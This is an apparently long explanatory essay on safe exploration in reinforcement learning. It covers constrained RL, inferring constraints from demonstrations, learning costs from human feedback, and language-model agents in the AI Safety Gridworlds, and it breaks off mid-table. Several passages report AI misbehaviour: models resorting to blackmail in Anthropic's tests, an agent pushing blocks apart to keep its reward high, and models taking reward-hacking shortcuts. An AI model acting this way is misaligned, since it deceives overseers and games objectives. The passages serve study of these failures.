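They tested the algorithm on two standard control problems. In one, a swinging pendulum incurred a cost whenever its angular speed exceeded 6, and the limit on cost was zero. In the other, a cart with a pole attached incurred a cost for moving more than 0.5 units from the centre. The algorithm incurred no cost in either problem over ten episodes of exploration. A version that used its best estimate of the dynamics instead of the worst case did incur costs, but it ended up with more reward.

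As and colleagues also tested a version for robots that learn from camera images in Safety Gym. It violated the constraints much less than the algorithms they compared it with, but only after a 200,000-step warm-up in which safety was not directly penalised. They explain that a neural network with random initial weights cannot realistically be safe without prior knowledge, and compare the warm-up to collecting data under supervision. The warm-up was less than 5% of the training data, but even at the rate Safety Gym's usual limit allows, it would include 5,000 unsafe steps.

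The methods therefore differ in what they leave unknown:

| Method | Unknown at the start | Given in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues | The safety quantity at most points | Which quantity to measure, its threshold, a safe seed and limits on its irregularity |
| Turchetta and colleagues | The steepness of most slopes | The slope limit, the result of each move, a safe seed and assumptions about smoothness |
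| Bıyık and colleagues | The results of most actions | A safe seed, known routes within it and limits on how much results can vary |
| As and colleagues | The dynamics | The cost function, its limit, a seed of safe policies and assumptions about smoothness |

These methods weaken the premise that people have to provide the criterion for harm only if providing it means listing the unsafe places or actions. The corridor robot, for example, could avoid a second boiler that its designers did not know about. The methods do not weaken the premise that any criterion people provide will be incomplete, because they avoid only the kinds of harm that the safety quantity measures or, for Bıyık and colleagues, the kinds that stop the robot from returning.

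### Why would an expert take the long way round?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and looks for prohibitions that would explain why experts pass up routes with a higher reward. Similarly, a new employee who sees her colleagues always walk around the office to reach the printer, even though a corridor leads straight to it, may conclude that the corridor is off limits. According to *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025), the method needs demonstrations from experts who act safely and earn as much reward as they safely can.

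Suppose the office is a grid with five columns and three rows, and a wall fills the three central cells of the middle row. The desk is in the bottom left corner and the printer is in the bottom right. The direct route along the bottom takes 4 steps and passes through three cells, A, B and C. The route around the top takes 8 steps. Each step loses 1 point, so the routes score −4 and −8. Ten experts walk from the desk to the printer, and all take the longer route.

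One way to formalise the inference uses the principle of maximum entropy, which says to assume as little as possible about the experts beyond their tendency to seek reward. If F is the set of forbidden cells, the probability that an expert takes route τ is

P(τ | F) = exp(r(τ)) / Z(F)

if the route avoids every cell in F, and zero if it does not. Here r(τ) is the route's total reward, and Z(F) is the sum of exp(r) over all the permitted routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm looks for the set F that makes the experts' behaviour most probable.

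If nothing is forbidden and experts never double back, the probability of the longer route is e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸), or about 0.018. The probability that ten experts would all choose it is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. If cell A is forbidden, the longer route is the only one left, so its probability is 1. The ten experts' choices are therefore overwhelming evidence that something on the direct route is forbidden.

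Forbidding a cell that no expert entered cannot make the demonstrations less probable, because it can only remove other routes from Z(F). Without a stopping rule, the method would therefore forbid every cell the experts had not visited. One such rule is to add a prohibition only if it makes the demonstrations at least ten times as probable. People choose that factor, which determines how strong the evidence must be before the agent acts on it.

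To calculate Z(F), the algorithm also has to know what the other routes are. It can use a map or a simulator, but without either, the agent would have to try the routes itself and so explore before it knew the constraints that were supposed to make exploration safe.

### Harms that tempt nobody

The evidence in the printer example is strong because the direct route is so much better. When there are only two routes, each demonstration supports forbidding the other one by a factor of

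1 + e^Δ,

where Δ is the extra reward the expert would have earned by taking it. For the direct route, Δ is 4 and the factor is about 56.

Suppose there is an empty side room off the longer route, and going in and out of it adds two steps. Then Δ is −2 and the factor is about 1.14. After ten experts walk past the room, a prohibition is still less than four times as likely as before. If the detour took 20 extra steps, the factor would be 1.000000002, and even a million demonstrations would reveal almost nothing, because experts would almost always skip the room whether or not it was dangerous.

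Demonstrations can provide strong evidence about harms that would have earned the expert more reward, but very little about harms that a reward-seeking expert has no reason to cause. This is a serious limitation for safe exploration, because an agent that does not yet know what its actions do may try things that no expert would bother with. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Human cleaners would have no reason to do this even if it were harmless, so the fact that they don't is little evidence that it is dangerous.

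Even when the experts clearly avoid something, their behaviour may not show what it is. Forbidding any one of A, B and C, any two of them, or all three explains the ten demonstrations equally well, so there are seven possible sets of constraints. A preference for fewer prohibitions narrows these to three, but the choice between them is arbitrary.

The wrong choice makes no difference as long as the robot only walks from the desk to the printer. But suppose the danger is a hole in the floor at B and the algorithm has forbidden only A. If the robot is next sent from the printer to fetch a box, it will be safe if the box is in C, but if the box is in B, it will go through C and fall into the hole. An inferred constraint may therefore transfer badly to a new task even if it explained the original behaviour perfectly, although Ray and colleagues hoped that constraints would transfer better than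 rewards do.

More varied demonstrations would help. An expert who walks from the desk into A to water a plant shows that A is allowed. An expert who fetches something from C shows that C is allowed, which leaves only B as a possible constraint. But the experts need a reason to go to A and C, and they must already know that those places are safe.

The inference also depends on how the designers describe the state. If the experts avoid the corridor only during meetings there, but the grid records only position, the demonstrations will include some paths that use the corridor and others that avoid it, and no set of forbidden cells can represent the real rule.

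### When the reward is also unknown

So far the algorithm has been given the experts' reward, which depends only on the number of steps. Suppose instead that the longer route passes a coffee machine, and that passing it is worth 10 points to the experts. The longer route then earns 2 points, and the direct route still earns −4. With nothing forbidden, each expert takes the longer route with probability about 0.998, and all ten take it with probability about 0.98, so the coffee machine explains their behaviour almost as well as a prohibition does.

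The difference matters if the rewards change. Suppose the robot can earn 20 points by delivering a document within 5 steps. If it has attributed the experts' behaviour to a liking for coffee, the direct route is worth 16 points and the longer route 2, so it will go through the corridor. If it has inferred a prohibition, it will still take the longer route.

Changing the experts' incentives could be one way to tell the two explanations apart. If they still took the longer route when the coffee machine was broken, or when they could earn a large bonus for speed, a prohibition would be much more plausible. Without such evidence, the algorithm can identify the constraint only because somebody has specified the reward. The method therefore still requires people to specify part of what they want, the reward, which it uses to infer another part, the constraint.

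### Careless experts and unsafe demonstrations

If one of the ten experts carelessly takes the direct route, the basic method can no longer forbid any cell along it, even if the other nine carefully avoid it. Forbidding one of those cells would give that expert's behaviour, and therefore the whole set of demonstrations, a probability of zero.

The algorithm can avoid this by allowing for mistakes, for example by assuming that experts break a prohibition 10% of the time. If the direct route is forbidden, the probability that nine experts avoid it and one takes it, in the order observed, is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.04. If nothing is forbidden, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the prohibition is again by far the better explanation. But somebody has to specify how often experts make mistakes, and if most of them take the direct route out of habit, the algorithm will probably infer that it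 is allowed.

Low and Kumar avoid relying on experts, noting that it is hard to collect demonstrations that are all safe and reward-maximising, and that practical data may include trajectories that are neither. Their method, TraCeS, learns from a mixture of safe and unsafe trajectories, each with a single label marking it as safe or unsafe. It is not given the cost function, the cost limit or even the number of constraints.

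Even with labels, the cost and the limit are hard to separate. In the simplest model that Low and Kumar consider, the probability that a trip is safe depends only on the limit minus the trip's total cost, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the prediction. If every trip in the data takes 10 steps and the true limit is 3, a model that adds 0.1 to the cost of every step and raises the limit to 4 will fit the labels equally well. But on a harmless trip of 100 steps, it will predict a cost of 10 and wrongly classify the trip as unsafe.

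After each step, TraCeS instead estimates how likely the trip is to be safe, and scores the step by dividing the new probability by the previous one. If the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.94 and then to 0.19, the last step scores about 0.2, so TraCeS treats it as the main reason the trip is probably unsafe. Multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole trip is safe. The agent then uses PPO-Lagrangian to maximise reward while keeping its trips mostly safe by this estimate. Low and Kumar normally aim for at least 90%, because requiring 100% would make the agent too cautious.

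The TraCeS paper reports that, on a variety of simulated control tasks, its method performed almost as well as PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true constraints in full. The labels came from a script that applied the true cost function and limit. The results are good evidence that the method can recover an existing written rule, but they do not test whether it can learn a constraint that nobody could write down.

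TraCeS also stores trajectories the agent generates during training, gets labels for some of them, and uses these to keep updating its estimates. It therefore gets a label for a new kind of harm only after the first accident. A target of 90% safe trajectories would also be far too lenient when an unsafe one could be catastrophic.

Demonstrations weaken the argument for a written specification more than safety measurements do, because nobody has to decide in advance what to measure. The experts may avoid something that no designer would have thought to list, and they may not be able to explain why. But the method still assumes that their behaviour is safe, and usually that the reward they were seeking is known. If all the cleaners in the office use the poisonous solvent, the basic method cannot forbid it, because that would rule out the demonstrations.

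## Learning what is unsafe from human judgments

Human cleaners never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, so watching them teaches a robot almost nothing about outlets. A person who saw the robot do it would know at once that it was dangerous. In some methods, people judge the agent's own behaviour, and a cost function is learned from their judgments. Nobody has to write the cost function or decide what to measure, and people can judge new kinds of behaviour as the agent develops them. Unlike a human blocker, the evaluator does not have to react in real time. But unless the behaviour is only imagined, people judge it after any harm has already happened.

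### From one label to a thousand costs

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents an algorithm called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The designers give it a reward function and a limit on total cost, and it infers the cost function. It assumes that each action in a given state is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1.

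Each round of training begins by running the current policy for a fixed number of episodes. Reviewing every episode would take too long, so the algorithm shows the evaluator only those with at least a set number of novel states. It sorts similar states into the same bin and counts a state as novel if its bin is still empty. As the robot begins to repeat itself, the evaluator has fewer episodes to review.

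The evaluator sees the whole episode, then labels it in segments. A segment is unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. A segment can be as short as one step or as long as an entire episode of 1,000 steps, in which case the label does not show which step was unsafe.

One way to spread the blame is to multiply the estimated probabilities that each step is safe, which gives the probability that the whole segment is. But over 1,000 steps this product collapses towards zero. Even if every step is 99% likely to be safe, the product is only about 0.00004. Chirra and colleagues found that training on it was unstable. They instead give every step the label of its segment and train a neural network to predict these labels. With enough data, the network's estimate of the probability that a step is safe approaches

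g / (g + b),

where g is how often the step occurs in safe segments and b is how often it occurs in unsafe ones. The algorithm assigns a cost of 1 if this is below one half.

Suppose the cleaning robot breaks a vase in a storeroom in 30 segments. Hitting the vase never occurs in a safe segment, so its estimate is 0. The storeroom doorway appears in those 30 segments and in 10 safe ones, so its estimate is 0.25, and the algorithm wrongly treats it as unsafe. The corridor outside appears in those 30 segments and in 70 safe ones, so its estimate is 0.7, and the algorithm correctly treats it as safe.

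If the labels are correct, all the errors are of the same kind as the doorway. An unsafe step can never occur in a safe segment, so the algorithm may mistake a safe step for an unsafe one, but not the reverse. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the limit under the learned cost also stays within it under the true cost. But they assume the feedback covers every state, so the proof does not apply to a harm the evaluator has not yet seen.

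The last step is to train the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, using the learned costs in place of the true ones. The new policy then produces the next round of episodes.

### Results with a scripted evaluator

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 standard control tasks and three driving scenarios. The table compares some of the results with those of PPO-Lagrangian given the true cost function. In Point Circle, a robot must stay between two boundaries, and in Walker2d, a walking robot must stay below a speed limit. The Goal and Push tasks involve avoiding obstacles.

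| Task | Episodes reviewed | Reward with learned cost | Reward with true cost | Unsafe behaviour with learned cost | Unsafe behaviour with true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% of steps | 0.4% of steps |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% of steps | 0.16% of steps |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 24.7 | 26.2 | 35.1 (limit 40) | 34.2 (limit 40) |
| Car Goal | 3,867 | 24.3 | 27.4 | 41.3 (limit 40) | 41.7 (limit 40) |
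| Point Push | 6,409 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 30.5 (limit 35) | 26.1 (limit 35) |

RLSF was therefore about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian, which used the true cost function, in most of these tasks, though it sometimes earned much less reward. The comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage, because its figures are averages over six runs, while those for PPO-Lagrangian come from its best run.

In the driving scenarios, where the cost depended on speed, position and distance from other cars, the two methods were about equally safe. Chirra and colleagues also trained the four-legged Doggo robot on costs learned from the simple Point robot, and it stayed as safe as it did with the true costs. This is some evidence that designers can reuse a description of harm, although the task stayed the same.

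In these experiments, a script rather than a person labelled the segments by looking up the true cost function. As with Low and Kumar's method, the results therefore show that the algorithm can recover a rule somebody had already written. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often noisy and recommend tests with people.

Some tasks also require more labeling than the number of episodes indicates. In Goal, Push and the driving scenarios, each segment was a single step, so the 7,892 episodes of Point Goal contain about 7.9 million steps to label. At 0.8 seconds each, the time Saunders and colleagues' overseers needed in Pong, labeling them would take about 73 days without a break. A person could save time by marking long safe stretches all at once, but the work would still be far more than the few thousand judgments a reader might infer from the table.

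### Harm before the first label

RLSF has no safety labels during its first round. A round is roughly 50,000 steps, since Chirra and colleagues equate 100,000 steps with about two rounds in a test of how much feedback the algorithm needs to store. If 2% of an untrained robot's steps are unsafe, it would take about 1,000 unsafe steps before the first labels arrive. The real figure could be much higher. In the driving scenarios, the untrained policy was so unsafe that any long segment would have contained a violation, so the researchers used single steps instead.

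Later rounds add more unsafe steps. If the reviewed episodes in Point Goal averaged only the permitted 40 unsafe steps each, they would contain about 316,000. Some of these occur because the limit is above zero, but even with a limit of zero, every unsafe label would apply to something the robot had already done.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

One solution is to show people hypothetical accidents. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called ReQueST. The agent starts without knowing the environment's dynamics, the reward function or which states are unsafe.

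The first step is to build a simulator. A neural network learns from recorded behaviour to predict the next state, given the current state and action. If the agent sees its environment as images, other networks compress each image into a few numbers and turn numbers like these back into images. The system can then produce a short video of behaviour the agent has never carried out.

A user labels each step of these films as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of four neural networks learns to predict the labels. The reward for a step is the sum of fixed values for the three labels, each weighted by the networks' average predicted probability of that label. In one task these values were 1, 0 and −10. If the average prediction for a step is 60% good, 30% neutral and 10% unsafe, its reward is 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.4, which gives the agent an incentive to avoid it even though it is probably good.

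ReQueST does not choose its films at random. It searches for four kinds of behaviour:

- Behaviour on which the four networks disagree. If two are sure that a step is unsafe and two are sure that it is not, the user's answer will be informative.
- Behaviour with a high predicted reward. If the user labels it as bad, the agent has been stopped from exploiting an error in the reward model.
- Behaviour with a low predicted reward. This supplies examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary data.
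- Behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled before.

The search also gives some weight to realism, as measured by the simulator, because the user may be unable to tell what an unrealistic film shows. If this weight is too high, ReQueST shows the user only films that resemble the recorded data.

When the user is satisfied with the reward model, the agent enters the real environment. At each step, it uses the simulator to compare possible plans and takes the first action of the plan with the highest predicted reward.

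### A trap the agent never entered

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task in which the agent must reach a goal without entering a trap. The agent starts near the goal during training, but in the opposite corner, near the trap, during testing. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state as unsafe without the agent visiting any, and the final agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected user feedback only on the agent's real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

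This is good evidence that imagined accidents can replace real ones if the simulator can depict them. But the researchers wrote the navigation task's dynamics into the simulator by hand and let ReQueST query the user about any position on the map, even if the agent could not reach it. They also simulated the user with a program that had the trap's location. The experiment therefore did not require ReQueST to infer that a place it had no information about might be dangerous.

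An experiment on recognising handwritten digits has the same limitation. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST did well by generating images of the missing digits and having them labelled, but Reddy and colleagues had trained its image generator on all ten digits.

In a car racing game, ReQueST had to learn its simulator from data collected by driving at random. The films with the lowest predicted reward showed the car leaving the road as quickly as possible, and removing this kind of question hurt performance most. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that collecting the driving data may itself involve visiting unsafe states. They suggest spreading this risk over many tasks that use the same simulator, or training the simulator on safe demonstrations by experts. Leike and Reddy (2019) also caution, in *Learning human objectives by evaluating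 hypothetical behaviours*, that such simulators are hard to build for environments with complicated dynamics.

### Cliffs and red blocks

About two years later, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent sees a three-dimensional arena in first person and has to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, it can fall off the edge of the arena. In the other, it must not touch two red blocks, because the distance between them determines its reward.

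To provide data for the simulator, twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arenas while trying to avoid the dangers. Two rounds of feedback took another 10 hours, during which a contractor watched 700 short videos and drew a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment.

In the cliff arenas, training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. Even in the best case, the ordinary agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Contractors caused all of the falls during ReQueST's training, by making mistakes as they explored. In the other arenas, only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task. The ordinary agent ignored the apples and pushed the blocks apart to set its reward permanently high.

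ReQueST's agent collected about two apples per episode in the cliff arenas, while the ordinary agent collected all three. Rahtz and colleagues also chose some of the reward model's settings by how well the resulting agents did in the "real" arena, which they note would not be possible in a real-world task. The count of unsafe acts therefore leaves out any that occurred while they were tuning the method.

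Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the training after removing every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block. The agent was about as safe as before. Training a simulator therefore does not always require recordings of accidents. It probably worked without them here because the contractors could see the edge getting closer and mark that as bad.

Some dangers come without such a warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe state becomes unsafe almost instantly. The simulator would have to predict the fall itself, which may not appear in its training data.

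### The written instructions

Rahtz and colleagues say that their method needs no procedural specification of safe behaviour, and nobody did program a cost function. But they had decided in advance what was unsafe and written it down in English in their instructions to contractors. They told contractors to draw the lowest possible value, −10, as soon as the agent got too close to the edge or to a red block, and said that avoiding these dangers mattered more than eating apples.

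Having people apply the rule still helped, because "too close to the edge" is easy to understand but hard to compute from pixel colours. The experiment is good evidence that people can convert a vague instruction into a cost function, but it did not test whether they would notice a danger that the instructions left out.

The instructions also told contractors to draw 0, the same value as for looking at a harmless wall, if a film was too blurred to make out. Contractors will therefore label a danger as neutral if the simulator cannot depict it clearly. This rule was sensible for an experiment with two known dangers, but when the dangers are unknown, it would be safer to treat blurred films as a reason not to act.

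### A vase, a solvent and a polished floor

A vase is the easy case because anyone can see it break and knows that this is bad. With RLSF, the robot would learn to avoid vases after breaking some. With ReQueST, it might learn without breaking any, but this would require recordings from offices with vases. A recording of somebody walking carefully past a vase would probably be enough.

The solvent that slowly poisons the staff is much harder to identify as unsafe. An evaluator who watches the robot clean for an hour sees a clean floor and labels the segment safe. Segments six months long would include the illness, but if the robot used the solvent every day, every segment would be unsafe. Then g would be zero for everything the robot did, and RLSF would classify all of it as unsafe, including emptying the bins. To identify the solvent, RLSF would need similar segments in which the robot didn't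 use it, and an evaluator who noticed that people fell ill only when it did.

ReQueST would have to simulate the effect of the solvent on people's health, which it could not learn from recordings of clean floors. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that users may be unable to judge very long-term decisions, such as a sequence of drug treatments. They suggest embedding ReQueST in a framework that helps people evaluate complex behaviour. This could help if somebody involved knows about solvents or can learn about them.

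Now suppose the robot polishes the floor until it shines, and every evaluator labels this as good. None of them has thought about a colleague who walks with crutches and is likely to slip. The harm is neither hidden nor long delayed, and any evaluator would agree that it was serious if somebody mentioned it. ReQueST could help by generating a film in which a person with crutches crosses the floor. But it probably wouldn't, because its four networks have all learned from the same labels and would give polishing the same high rating. Its search for novelty might produce such a film by chance, if the recordings included anyone with crutches.

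### Errors that more labels would fix

If evaluators make careless mistakes independently of one another, consulting more evaluators helps. If each has a 20% chance of mislabelling a film, the majority of nine will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But if they share a blind spot, and each has a 90% chance of calling the polished floor safe, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time.

More labels can also correct some of RLSF's excessive caution. If the robot passes through the storeroom doorway in enough safe segments, g will exceed b and the doorway will count as safe. But Chirra and colleagues note that a policy avoids places where the learned cost is too high, so it may never collect the labels that would correct the error.

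People often find it easier to say which of two trajectories is better than to label each one, and researchers usually interpret their answers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a larger difference in score makes a preference for the higher-scoring trajectory more likely. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) points out that two sets of costs can produce the same ranking and have very different averages. For example, three trips with costs of 0, 1 and 2 have the same order as three with costs of 0, 1 and 100. If a policy is equally likely to produce each trip, its average cost is 1 in the first case and about 34 in the second, so with a limit of 5 on average cost, it is safe only in the first case.

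The paper adds that standard Bradley–Terry models tend to infer symmetric costs, whereas real safety costs are usually heavy-tailed, with a few outcomes far worse than the rest. The evaluators would have to convey how bad the worst outcomes are, for example by saying whether each trip is acceptable, because more rankings of the same trips would not solve this problem.

Someone also has to separate safety from everything else people care about. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) observes that earlier methods do this explicitly, by assuming a known task reward or asking separate questions about the task and about safety. Its method instead learns from preferences that mix several unknown objectives. This requires less from the designers but may make it harder to tell whether a person preferred one trip because it was safer or faster.

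### Correcting a mistake after the first accident

A learned constraint can start out incomplete. If a colleague slips on the polished floor, evaluators can begin to label polishing as unsafe, and the next policy will avoid it. A handwritten cost function can also be corrected, but somebody has to find the gap and rewrite the code, whereas a system like RLSF routinely collects new labels. Early omissions therefore matter less in such a system, because each is corrected after the first accident it causes.

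This is a strong defence when accidents are cheap and people can tell what caused them. If a robot in a test laboratory causes 50 kinds of damage that nobody foresaw, once each and at $100 a time, the laboratory loses $5,000 and gets a much better cost function. A designer who tried to predict all 50 might spend more than that and still miss some.

It is much weaker if one of the accidents could be a catastrophe. If each of the 50 accidents has an independent 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of at least one death is about 39%. Correcting the cost function afterwards protects only the next person. In Chirra and colleagues' account, when the learned cost of a state is too low, the policy visits that state and receives feedback that corrects the error. The error is therefore corrected only by having the accident.

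Plaut and colleagues consider the problem hopeless if an agent can learn only by trying actions, because any untried action might be disastrous. Asking for help avoids this, but only if the agent asks before it acts. ReQueST similarly asks a user about simulated actions, so the user can correct the reward model any number of times before the agent acts. The model can therefore be corrected without accidents, but only for harms that the simulator can depict and the user recognises.

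A newer method, from *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tries to keep the agent safe while people are still judging its real behaviour. It requires every policy run during training to meet the safety limits, including the slightly altered policies used to find out which changes would help. Evaluators answer yes or no to whether a response is harmless enough, and compare pairs of responses. The algorithm uses the answers to estimate the policy's margin, which is how far its average harmlessness is above the required minimum, and subtracts an allowance for error.

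The algorithm maximises helpfulness plus a multiple of the logarithm of this margin. The slope of the logarithm is 1 divided by the margin, so the pressure to stay away from the limit is 2 when the margin is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.01. The algorithm also limits each update so that the policy cannot lose more than half its margin at once.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on a small language model, and none of the policies they ran with it had an estimated margin below zero. With an earlier method based on an adjustable penalty, 43.5% of the main policies did. The new method ended with a lower helpfulness score, 2.74 compared with 2.94, from a starting score of 2.39. Other models simulated the evaluators and gave about 79 million yes-or-no answers in each run, far more than real people could provide, even though the researchers adjusted only eight parameters.

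Chen and colleagues prove that the method stays within its limits with high probability if the starting policy already meets every limit with some margin. Somebody also has to choose the requirements and thresholds before training starts. If the list covers toxicity and privacy but leaves out dangerous medical advice, the algorithm has no limit on such advice to enforce. The limits apply only to averages, so the guarantee does not rule out a first catastrophe.

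People can sometimes learn from a near miss instead. If the colleague with crutches slips but grabs a desk, the evaluators learn almost as much as they would from a broken hip. The contractors in the cliff arenas also labelled near misses when they marked the agent down for approaching the edge. The porcelain cup breaks without such a warning, so Rahtz and colleagues suggest letting the robot practise with plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator generalises. But whoever replaces the cups must already know that the porcelain one would break and that this would matter.

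## Whether a language model's prior knowledge can replace a written specification

A large language model is trained to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, so it has already learned that porcelain breaks on stone and that people mind when it does. If such a model controls the robot, designers may not need to list fragile objects, film accidents or collect labels. They could rely instead on what the model learned from written accounts of past accidents.

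Amodei and colleagues similarly argued in 2016 that an agent can often predict that an action is dangerous without trying it. Their example is a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to tell which is safer.

The book helps because it describes what tigers do and shows that people don't want to be mauled. An agent that knew only how tigers behave could predict a mauling without knowing that anyone would object to it. A language model's training text contains both kinds of information.

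### Who supplied the knowledge

A language model's prior knowledge is a specification in the broad sense, because the agent can use it to identify unsafe outcomes. It works like advice from a mentor or an overseer, except that people made the judgments years earlier and for other purposes. The knowledge comes partly from everyone whose accident reports, recipes, novels and complaints went into the training text, and partly from the company that chose the text and then trained the model further on examples of good behaviour.

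A language model's prior knowledge is a good answer to the claim that somebody must write a definition of harm for each agent. Nobody has to warn a cleaning robot against putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet if the model that controls it would already classify that as a bad idea. But the model's information about harm still comes from people, so this answer doesn't refute the broader thesis.

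Prior knowledge also helps the agent guess well, but it doesn't guarantee that the guess is right. Suppose a model looks at two stacks of paper and correctly picks out the rubbish 95% of the time. If it clears 20 desks, it has about a 64% chance of throwing away something an owner needs. If the stacks look the same and the model knows nothing about the owner, it can do no better than the robot that had never read anything.

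Language models also learn things from their training text that nobody wants an agent to learn. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in tests that they would sometimes resort to blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes this behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way. If it is right about the cause, the model learned from the same body of text both that blackmail is wrong and that an AI might be expected to try it.

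### Language models in the gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested how well this knowledge works without instructions. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds into text and tested four models from 2025 on them: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each environment, with no training on the task.

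The prompt contained a map made of characters, the character that marked the model's position, the four directions it could move in, and its last few observations and moves, with instructions to reason before choosing the next move. It did not mention a goal, a reward or a standard of safety, even on Island Navigation. Çağatan and Zhao left these out partly so that the models would not recognise the environments, which have been public since 2017.

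The table gives average scores. Island Navigation has one score because its reward and its safety standard are the same. For the other environments, the visible reward comes first, followed by the score under the hidden standard.

| Model | Island Navigation | Absent Supervisor | Sokoban | Tomato Watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.7 | 14.8 / 0.4 | 37.4 / 28.5 | 10.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 13.3 / 3.4 |
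| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.2 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.5 | 25.8 / 12.3 | 32.3 / 22.8 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

On Island Navigation, all four models scored close to the maximum. Their scores varied so little that none of them can have entered the water, because a model that drowned even once would have missed the 50 points for reaching the goal. The algorithms that Leike and colleagues trained learned to avoid the water by entering it more than 100 times.

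This supports the reply, though the test was easy. The models had the whole map, so there was little to explore. Entering the water also ends the episode, so a model optimizing only for reaching the goal would have avoided the water too.

The models did much worse by the hidden standards. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a cell where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present, but under the hidden standard it loses points every time. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were probably not taking advantage of the supervisor's absence. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the cell was forbidden, and they treated it as ordinary floor.

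In Sokoban, the agent can push a box into a corner and never get it out. Çağatan and Zhao do not consider the gap between the two scores large here, but the gaps run from 6.4 to 9.5, and the original rules deduct at most 10 points for the box. If the new version keeps those rules, Qwen3-235B-Thinking must have left the box in a corner in at least 90% of its episodes.

Warnings against walking a robot into water are common in text, but whether a particular box should stay movable depends on who owns it and what they want it for. A person with the same map and no instructions might also push the box into the corner. This suggests that prior knowledge can replace a definition of harm when nearly everyone would agree about the harm, but is much less useful when only the designers know the standard.

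### What stating the goal changed

The models may have failed only because the task was unclear. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in Boat Race, where an agent should complete laps of a track but can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.1 by the hidden standard without instructions and 22.0 when instructed to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.4 without instructions.

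They conclude that the prompt was not the main problem, because a capable model can infer the task from the map. But one sentence of instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models. The instruction also described the task rather than a safety standard. A closer test of the reply would be to tell the models in Sokoban to keep the box movable and check whether they do.

A good score can also come from a misunderstanding. In an environment that tests whether agents avoid being shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 by the hidden standard, where the maximum is about 40. Its reasoning showed that it walked into the interruption cell because it mistook the cell for an object to collect.

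Knowing what is dangerous was not always enough either. In another environment, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the cells marked L as lava, but in one episode it miscounted the columns, thought it was standing below a gap and moved up into the lava. A longer list of dangers would not have prevented this mistake. The model scored −34.1 on average in this environment, where the maximum is about 40.

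Safe exploration usually involves learning, so what happens to prior knowledge during training also matters. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on Island Navigation. The three smallest learned to head for the water. They appear to have mistaken it for the goal, perhaps because both end the episode. An agent that wandered for 50 steps lost 50 points, while one that drowned on its second step lost about 2, so training reinforced the mistake. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but in only one of its runs. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from its reward to seek out a danger that a more capable model avoids without instruction. It does not show that training erased prior knowledge, because these models had also done badly before training.

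### Learning a constraint from text

Designers could also use a language model to extract constraints from written examples. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes a method that takes two sets of demonstrations, one of good behaviour and one of bad. One of the paper's illustrations is a text game in which the player drinks a poison potion and dies.

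Their experiment was simpler. An agent crosses a five-by-five grid of rooms, reading sentences such as "You are in room (2, 2)" and replying with commands such as "go north". One room is a danger zone. The good demonstrations reach the goal without entering it, and the bad ones enter it. The method uses these demonstrations to estimate how likely each command in each room is to break the constraint. The agent then earns 1 point for reaching the goal and, for each command it gives, loses half the estimated probability that the command breaks the constraint. Later in training, a second room becomes dangerous, like a fire spreading through a building.

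Chua and colleagues tried the method with DistilBERT, a small language model, and compared it with a constraint that they wrote by hand. These are the results before the second danger appeared:

| Constraint | Success rate | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.34 |
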